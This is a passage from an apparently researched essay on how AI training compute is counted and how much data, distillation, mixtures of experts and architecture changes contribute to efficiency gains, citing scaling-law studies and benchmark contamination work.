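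| Student's training | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 6.3 |
| Also the teacher's forward passes | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.4 |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 6.9 × 10²² | 0.44 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.06 |

Training the student is six times as efficient as ordinary training if the teacher's training compute is left out, and about seventeen times less efficient if it is counted. In this example, distillation breaks even only if that compute is divided among at least 53 students.

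DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute, according to an essay on software progress by Epoch AI. The 3 percent covers only the student's training run, and the two runs together used more compute than the teacher's alone.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute level that rises with the size of the student. If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training always gives a lower loss. Distillation's advantage in the first case therefore comes from the compute already used to train the teacher.

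The chain can be longer. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which had itself learned partly from an earlier version of R1 based on DeepSeek-V2.5. A count based on V3's parameters and tokens leaves out the computation that went into that teacher.

### Public evidence on frontier models

Outsiders can estimate the total training compute of some frontier models, but seldom how it divides between stages. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOPs was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but does better at tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI achieved this by giving a smaller model more post-training. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Outsiders can't tell from these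 ratios how much compute either company started from.

Outsiders sometimes have to guess even the base model. Ho and Berg use GPT-4o as the base model for o3, but they consider it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, which would give o3 a different pre-training count.

Spending figures give a partial view of the computation that a pre-training count leaves out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of final training runs for released models, including post-training, as a share of each company's research and development spending on compute. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, and it was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The remaining spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies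 never released. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual FLOPs than of spending.

A pre-training count leaves out the large amount of compute used to serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and running its products.

### Pre-training compute or a broader total

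Pre-training FLOPs are the easiest compute variable to use, because developers publish parameter and token counts more often than details of later stages, and they set pre training compute directly by choosing N and D. Using this count also avoids having to decide how to allocate a teacher's training compute, a choice that changed the total by a factor of 100 in the invented example.

A total that includes more than pre-training is closer to the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Reproducing Composer 1.5 would take more than twice its pre-training compute, and a developer without a teacher model would need more compute to produce a distilled student than the student's own training run uses.

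Adding everything up also has a flaw, because it treats all FLOPs as equally useful. Epoch AI illustrates the early returns to reasoning training with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. It estimates that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training. The first would cost an extra $4 million and the second an extra $400 million, so a dollar of post-training bought at least 100 times as much improvement. Similarly, counting o1's reasoning training would raise its compute total by less than 20 percent, but its GPQA score rose as much as it would have from a ninefold increase in pre-training. Most of the gap between o1 and GPT-4o therefore remains whether or not the total includes reasoning training.

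Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by including pre-training and reinforcement learning separately in their formula. Outsiders cannot yet do the same for frontier models, because developers publish too little about post-training compute. Pre-training FLOPs are still a reasonable variable for Zhang and colleagues' question of what a given pre-training budget can attain. But the answer should include a date, because the same budget attains more as developers add post-training, use better teacher models and allow longer answers.

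## How much does the training data change results at the same compute?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores substantially higher than GPT-3 (2020) on the knowledge test MMLU, although the two took about the same training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this example and suggests that better data may account for most gains of this kind. It cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the best argument for that view. Millidge compares the open model families Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. Their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a corpus that is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. The essay also proposes testing this by training an old and a new model design on both an old and a new corpus, all at the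 same compute.

### Crossing recipes with corpora

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger version of this test. They took one openly published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe here means the architecture, optimiser and training settings, but not the data. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. Newer corpora of this kind often rely on a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model.

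Patel and Han trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and context length. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from its own corpus. The models had learned from different kinds of text, so their losses were not comparable, and Patel and Han made the final comparison with OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then asked how little compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the score of the 2019 one.

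At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the compute-equivalent gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for models. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large, which is the ratio of the two factors. Because the gains multiply, comparing their logarithms is fairer, and by that measure data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Patel and Han also conclude that the two gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted each OLMES score as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This sum explains 88 percent of the variance. The remaining 12 percent contains interactions and noise, which they could not separate because they ran each combination only once.

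Their joint estimate complicates this conclusion. The separate gains average a factor of 1.24 a year for models and 1.51 for data, which would multiply to about 1.87 if they were independent. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured 1.57. Over six years that compounds to a factor of about 15, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models multiply to 44. Both findings can be true, because effects that add up in test scores at one budget multiply in compute only if all the scaling curves are straight and parallel. But the credit due to data then depends on which gain is counted first. If the model gain of 3.7 is counted first, better data adds a factor of about 4, and if the data gain of 12 is counted first, better models add a factor of about 1.25.

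Several choices affect the exact figures. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the peak learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty about the model gains to exceed their error bars. They calculate compute as 6ND without embedding parameters, which makes small models look more compute-efficient than they are. Counting embeddings would lower the data gain from 12 to roughly 10 or 11, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and Pearce and Song's relation between parameter counts with and without embeddings. The results also depend on which corpus represents each year. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources including biomedical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with the general questions in OLMES.

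The experiment's small scale is a larger limitation, as Patel and Han stress. They expect data quality to matter less in bigger models, because a large model can absorb almost any text while a small one has little capacity to waste on bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. But model improvements may matter more at scale. Many of them are meant to keep large training runs stable or within memory limits, and they bring little or no gain in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

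However, the measured data gain over OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, could grow with compute simply because newer corpora are bigger, even if their quality advantage shrank. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run uses up OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, just above the largest budget in the experiment. A run of 10²³ FLOPs would need 64 passes over the corpus.

### From loss to test results

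Compute affects test results in two steps. More compute lowers the loss on ordinary text, and a lower loss on text usually brings better results on tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the second step with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They related two losses of the same model with a shifted power law:

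L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on a general collection of text, and L_y is the loss on a test, measured on the correct answers only. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of L_x and L_y that a model trained on a given corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. When the two losses are plotted against each other, all checkpoints from one set-up fall close to a single curve. Further training moves a model along the curve towards lower losses.

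Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture generally moved it only slightly. Changes in model size, context length, learning rate and its schedule, or weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) had almost no effect. They also planned to compare two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, but the Adam runs mostly failed to converge, so they tested optimiser settings but could not compare the algorithms.

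The table gives some of their results for a Llama-type transformer with 417 million parameters and for Mamba, a recurrent model with 421 million, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. The first loss is averaged over five text collections and the second over five tests.

| Training corpus | Model | Loss on text | Loss on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
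| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same loss on text, but their losses on the tests differ by 0.74. On either corpus, switching from Llama to Mamba changes the loss on the tests by at most 0.16.

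A likely reason is that a model reduces its loss by learning the regularities in its corpus, so the corpus determines how useful those regularities are on a test. Two architectures that reach the same loss on the same text have probably learned much the same things, even if one needed more compute. In the formula, both floors, E_x and E_y, depend on the corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that current architectures have similar built-in preferences for some solutions over others, but leave open whether the models also represent language in similar ways.

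More than four fifths of the gap in average loss between those two Llama models comes from MMLU, which tests school and university knowledge. The loss on MMLU is 2.24 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.33 after training on C4. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, the C4 model does slightly better.

These results don't measure the first step, the amount of compute needed to reach a given loss. In Saunders and colleagues' runs, the transformer reached a lower loss than RWKV at every compute budget. Such a difference puts one model further along the curve relating the losses, but it need not move the curve. Architecture can therefore have "limited impact" on the relation between losses and still have a large effect on compute efficiency. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for efficiency and concentrate on the corpus for performance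 on tests.

Some publicly released models did not fit the expected curves, perhaps because they used the same table for input and output embeddings. The models Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, with about 420 million parameters in the main comparisons.

### Training on the test task

Part of the advantage of newer corpora may come from text that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers might add question-and-answer exercises to the pre-training text, or choose a data mix because it raised benchmark scores in small trials. This differs from cheating, which means training a model on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons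 between models misleading.

They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the equation

score = r + b · max(0, log C − c) + θ · New + error

where r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores begin to rise with compute, b is the slope above that point, and New is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones. Around that date, developers' reports began to mention practices that might count as training on the test task. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models at the same pre-training compute. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

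Next, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional training on task-like data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores still rose steeply with compute, so the extra training had not simply brought all models to the same score.

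They also reproduced the advantage by training some copies of the older models on the task data and leaving others alone, which created gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the gaps.

Another experiment suggests that much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU is skill with the question format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the continuation it assigns the highest probability. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format at the same compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to the cloze format almost eliminated the newer models' lead.

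A later paper, *Soft contamination*, studies the related problem of training text that repeats the content of a test question in different words. Such text can help a model answer that question and others from the same benchmark. A search for exact copies of test questions would not detect it.

Some of Patel and Han's 12-fold gain may come from implicit training on the test task, because they did not give their models a common round of task training. Using a classifier to select documents that improve benchmark scores would count as implicit training. Results for the Pile are a reason to take this possibility seriously. It was one of the weakest corpora in Patel and Han's comparison, but Pythia, a model family trained on it, followed nearly the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all three on the same task data.

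In cloze format, newer released models had no lead on ARC and HellaSwag at equal compute, even though Patel and Han measured large data gains on this kind of test. Data gains may shrink with scale, since the released models used roughly 10 to 100,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment. Another possible explanation is that developers now train small models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number to make them cheaper to run. This wastes some training compute and could cancel an advantage from better data.

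A developer who wants to know what MMLU score a budget can achieve should count the gain from task-like data as a real improvement, because the higher score is attainable. Someone who uses MMLU to judge general knowledge should exclude that gain, or at least not count it in full.

### Do the best corpora stay the best as compute grows?

Developers can't afford to test many corpora at full scale, so they usually compare them in small runs. This works only if the ranking stays the same in larger ones. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two forms of scaling law that give different answers. Both add the data mix, w, to the Chinchilla formula:

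- Additive law: L = L∞(w) + A/N^x + B/D^y
- Joint law: L = L∞(w) + A(w)/N^x + B(w)/D^y

Under the additive law, the mix changes only the floor, so the mix with the lowest floor is best at every scale. Under the joint law, the mix also changes how much the model gains from more parameters or tokens, so rankings can reverse as scale increases. In an invented example, mix P has a floor of 1.80 and an excess loss of 0.60 above it at some budget, while mix Q has a floor of 1.75 and an excess loss of 0.70. P's total loss is lower, at 2.40 against 2.45. If 100 times the compute halves both excess losses, the two mixes tie at 2.10. Beyond that point Q is better, so a small trial would pick the wrong mix for a larger run.

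In experiments, the broad ranking of corpora stays fairly stable as models get larger. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the training recipe fixed while participants select training text from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Across corpora, the correlation between results at the smallest scale and results at 7 billion parameters was 0.838, and it rose to 0.956 and 0.982 for the next two scales.

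Corpora that give similar results are harder to rank. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They measured how often the better of two corpora in small runs was also the better one at 1 billion parameters. Predicting the order took much less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and some tests were hard to predict at any size. For the compute they used, eight methods that extrapolated a scaling law from several sizes did no better than ranking the corpora at one small size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same models, reports that at very small scales benchmark accuracy is noisy or no better than chance, while loss on generic text is a poor predictor of test results.

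Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that data sets often changed rank as scale increased. They made 23 data sets from Common Crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite pages, and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The choice of data set changed both the exponents and the coefficients of the fitted scaling law. A data set with a better exponent tended to have a worse coefficient, so it did worse at small scale and better at large scale.

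The data also changed p, the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. It was 0.477 for one lightly processed data set and about 0.30 to 0.34 for four filtered ones. All five fits come from one study that counted compute the same way throughout, so differences in counting cannot explain the gap.

The reversals within the measured range are more convincing than those projected for larger models. At the compute of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model, Ardalani and colleagues predict best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of up to 182 between data sets. But Llama 3.1 took about 4,000 times as much compute as their largest model would have needed with their longest token budget. Some of the fitted loss floors are also implausibly low. One is 0.05, which would mean that a perfect model could predict the text almost without error. If the fitted floor is too low,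 the fitted exponent shifts to compensate, and the error grows as the curve extends to larger budgets.

The best mix can change with compute because good text runs out. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), Shukor and colleagues fitted a law that predicts loss from the mix, the model size and the number of tokens. They needed only a few small runs to find mixes that also worked well in much larger models. But their law assumes an unlimited supply of each kind of text, which they call unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) drops this assumption. Each repetition of the scarce text brings less benefit, so the best share depends on how much of it exists and on the compute budget. The scarce text can be repeated many more times when it is mixed with ordinary text than when it is used alone, and larger models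 learn more from the same limited supply.

Ardalani and colleagues found that the best mix of natural and rewritten text shifts with scale, as in Roberts and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can reliably rule out a bad corpus with a small trial, but such a trial is less reliable for choosing the exact mix for a much larger run.

### A gain of 3 or of 12?

Gundlach and colleagues studied the growth in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and estimate that better data contributed a factor of about 3, though they call the figure highly uncertain. Patel and Han's figure of 12 measures something different, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

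Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They took their figure from DataComp-LM, where most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs. The same study reports a gain of 10 for its own filtered corpus, DCLM-Baseline. That corpus appeared in 2024, after the period that Gundlach and colleagues cover. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of corpora:

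| Corpora compared | Measure | Compute (FLOPs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most older web corpora, with one another (Li and colleagues) | Benchmarks | 10²⁰ to 10²² | Up to 3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, with earlier corpora (Li and colleagues) | Benchmarks | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 10 |
| UltraFineWeb, with OpenWebText (Patel and Han) | OLMES | 10¹⁹ | 12 |

Some readers also got a factor of about 3 from the efficiency gain left unexplained in an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which accounted for 6,930 out of an estimated total of 22,000. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter said that, on a naive reading, data could have contributed at most this factor. A co-author of the paper replied that they had not claimed that data fills the gap. The current version accounts for only 3,360, which raises the unexplained factor to 6.5. That factor may include better data, better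 tokenizers, many small innovations, or an error in a fitted exponent, so it can't be used to estimate any one of them.

The total of 22,000 is also a poor basis for estimating the value of data, because it measures progress by loss on text. A corpus full of clear explanations and worked problems can greatly improve test scores without making a model better at predicting ordinary web pages. The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on text but very different results on MMLU. Patel and Han use benchmarks, which reflect this kind of gain but also reflect gains from training on the test task.

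Differences in compute explain less of the disagreement than expected. Li and colleagues found a gain of 10 with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, so the benefit of careful filtering does not seem to disappear by 10²² FLOPs. However, the two studies used different baselines, so we cannot tell from the two figures whether the gain from a given pair of corpora rises or falls with scale. Both studies also used far less compute than frontier models, for which the supply of good text is a more serious constraint.

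Developers who switch from an ordinary web corpus to the best filtered one can reasonably expect to gain about 10 points on general-knowledge benchmarks, at compute up to 10²² FLOPs. The gain is probably much smaller for developers who already filter carefully.

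## How much does the architecture change results at the same compute?

From 2017, the transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier recurrent architecture that reads text one token at a time and has no attention. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds, the transformer always needed less compute, and its advantage grew with the size of the run. Most later refinements of the transformer have brought gains of less than a factor of two, and these gains seem about the same at every size.

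### Constant gains and growing gains

The compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), captures this difference. If each design follows its own scaling law above the same loss floor, the new one matches what the old one achieves with C at a compute C′ that satisfies

A_new · C′^(−α_new) = A_old · C^(−α_old)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

f(C) = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

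When the two exponents are equal, C drops out, so the new design saves the same factor of compute at every scale. When the new exponent is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute. This gain can be below 1 in small runs, so a researcher who tests only small models might reject a design that does better in large ones.

### Refinements of the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and retuned the learning rate. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all of them reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only 0.5 percent.

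| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

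Multiplying the gains measured for individual components overstates their combined gain. The separate gains from the modern activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule multiply to 3.55, but a "retro" transformer with the older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. With the switch from LSTMs included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern design than in the one it was built for, so testing one component at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

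The size of this effect depends on whether it is estimated from lines fitted across many model sizes, which give 1.33 and 7.9, or from individual training curves, which give 2.7 and 5.9. The 2.7 from the training curves is not so far below 3.55.

The retro and modern transformers have fitted exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same. That is reasonable within their range of compute, but over a further five orders of magnitude the difference would multiply the gain by about 1.6.

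### From LSTMs to transformers

For the larger comparison, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They fitted a learning-rate rule for each architecture. The scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so f(C) grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

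The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.7. According to the fitted line, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach 4.4 as to reach 5.3, and 100^0.28 is 3.6, which accounts for nearly all of that growth.

The move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens also brought a gain that depends on scale, although it didn't change the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct, worked out the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives a compute gain of 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²², and about 18 times at 10²⁴. The 3.7 is their estimate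 for 2023. It describes actual progress only if developers had been following Kaplan's rule, which is unknown for many models.

Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their compute level for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain for the switch from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's balance. The rebalancing contributes the factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute 2.6, most of it from an assumed factor of 2 for mixtures of experts. Multiplied together, these give the factor of about 3,360 that their paper accounts for. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the total comes from the switch to transformers and the rebalancing, the two changes whose gains grow with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same changes might give a factor of only 20.

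The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 65,000 in compute. The result depends mainly on the gap between the two exponents, which is 0.026. If the gap were 25 percent narrower or wider and the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs stayed as measured, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Changing the exponent but keeping the fitted coefficient gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changes the losses in the range that the experiments covered.

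The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about tuning, because they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Their LSTMs also had a single layer, which beat two layers at the sizes they tested, but nobody knows whether it would still do so with thousands of times the compute. The transformer's advantage could instead be larger than measured, because these runs used sequences of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers owe part of their advantage to long contexts.

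The evidence that the gain grows is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023. The growth is visible within the measured range, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs.

### Progress relative to what?

When an architecture's efficiency gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all with the same design, whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The paper assumes they are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

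A forum essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a simpler example. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer that switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards only bought more compute would appear to have improved its algorithms tenfold in seven years, or by about 39 percent a year. The essay's author, who disclaims expertise, guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 are worth about a factor of 10 on top of the transformer and its proper tuning.

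Both rates in the example from Gundlach and colleagues are valid. The 63 percent is relevant to a developer that would otherwise still be training LSTMs, but one that already uses transformers would get none of it by waiting a year with the same budget.

### Active and total parameters

The zero in that example comes from assuming that mixtures of experts save compute by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* objects that this factor also grows with compute and is probably larger than 2.

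A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in a transformer layer with many separate networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, so training compute is about 6 × N_active × D. But any token may need any expert, so the hardware has to store all of them, and memory use depends on the total number of parameters.

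The test model in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Using total parameters in the compute formula would give 10²³, 20 times too much. Active parameters are therefore the right count for the compute axis, but they don't reflect the extra capacity that makes the model better than a dense one trained with the same compute.

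Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and fitted a law for the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense transformers. It predicts a gain of over 7 at 10²² FLOPs for a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts. To test this, they trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute, but it needs more memory because it has almost three times as many parameters. Because both models used the same number of tokens, the test doesn't show how they would compare if each divided its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way.

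The fitted coefficients imply that the gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. Using this law instead of the constant factor of 2 would change the zero in the earlier example to about 15 percent a year. The size of the gain is less certain than its growth, since Forethought also cites a study that estimates a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOPs. Replacing 2 with 7 in the historical total would raise it from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. However, that total stops at 2023, and much of the work on how to scale the number of experts came later.

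### How sparse should a model be?

Sparsity is the share of a model that is unused for a given token. Tian and colleagues kept the compute per token fixed and added experts until 0.8 percent were active. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the sparsest model had the lowest loss.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found the same when they let total parameters grow freely. When they capped the total, there was a best level of sparsity. Under a cap, making more experts idle leaves fewer active parameters, and at some point the model does too little computation on each token. This best level rises with model size and falls as the training budget grows.

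They also report that the relation between sparsity and loss looked about the same at every budget. This is compatible with the finding that the gain grows with compute. Loss falls more slowly as compute rises, so matching an equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute in a bigger run.

Lower loss did not always lead to better test results. In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss on ordinary text, though not at language understanding, common sense or world knowledge. The researchers suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token when answering, and found that step-by-step reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. The reading comprehension result is an exception to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture barely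 affects the relation between loss on text and loss on tests.

Very sparse models also use hardware less efficiently, which a FLOP count doesn't include. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Loss again kept falling up to the highest sparsity they tested, about 98 percent. But tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts, and on 512 GPUs the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest.

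Sarkar and colleagues then searched for the best model that 256 GPUs could train in 20 days. The predicted best has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion in total, a sparsity of 95.6 percent. It would complete 1.23 × 10²³ FLOPs in that time, while a denser design would complete 1.94 × 10²³ but still end with a higher loss. These predictions extrapolate about 150 times beyond the largest run used to fit the law, but they also trained selected designs of up to 250 billion total parameters. As the method had predicted, the ranking of those designs by loss reversed when they were compared at equal hardware time instead of equal FLOPs.

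A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times, which adds FLOPs without adding parameters, the opposite of a mixture of experts. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a scaling law to models that combine the two and uses it to find the best design for a fixed amount of training compute. If the weights must fit in 3 gigabytes of memory, the predicted best model has 1 billion active parameters and 8 experts, and runs its layers twice. With 10 gigabytes, it has 1.6 billion active parameters and 16 experts, and runs its layers once.

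### Can an architecture change the exponent?

Many researchers expect a new architecture to shift the scaling curve without making it steeper. The roughly constant gap between RWKV and the transformer in Saunders and colleagues' runs fits that expectation. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a theoretical argument for it. They argue that three general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models:

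- The softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, makes learning slow down in a particular way, so one part of the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
- A model packs more concepts into its layers than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference falls in proportion to width.
- Successive layers act like repeated estimates whose errors average out, so another part of the loss falls in proportion to depth.

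At the best shape and allocation, the loss exceeds its floor by c · C^(−1/6), where C is compute. Architecture and data can change c but not the exponent. Reducing c could still be very valuable, since the compute needed for a given loss is proportional to c⁶. A 10 percent reduction would be equivalent to 1.9 times the compute.

Liu and Gore show that published losses from several model families, including Chinchilla's, fit these exponents well. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. It applies to large, well-trained models, so the lower exponents from Gundlach and colleagues' tiny transformers don't refute it. The hypothesis is harder to reconcile with Ardalani and colleagues' finding that the choice of corpus changes exponents.

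*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error of mixtures of experts, with the same exponent for the amount of data as for dense networks. A real model's error could fall faster than this bound, so the derivation does not rule out the growing gains that Tian and colleagues measured.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence that architecture can change the exponent. They trained eight series of models with budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. One modification, the boundary operator, rescales the numbers passing between groups of layers and adds back the first group's output. Another, model growth, copies the middle layers partway through training, then continues training the deeper network. The table gives the compute-equivalent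 gain over a standard transformer.

| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra depth only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Extra depth and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
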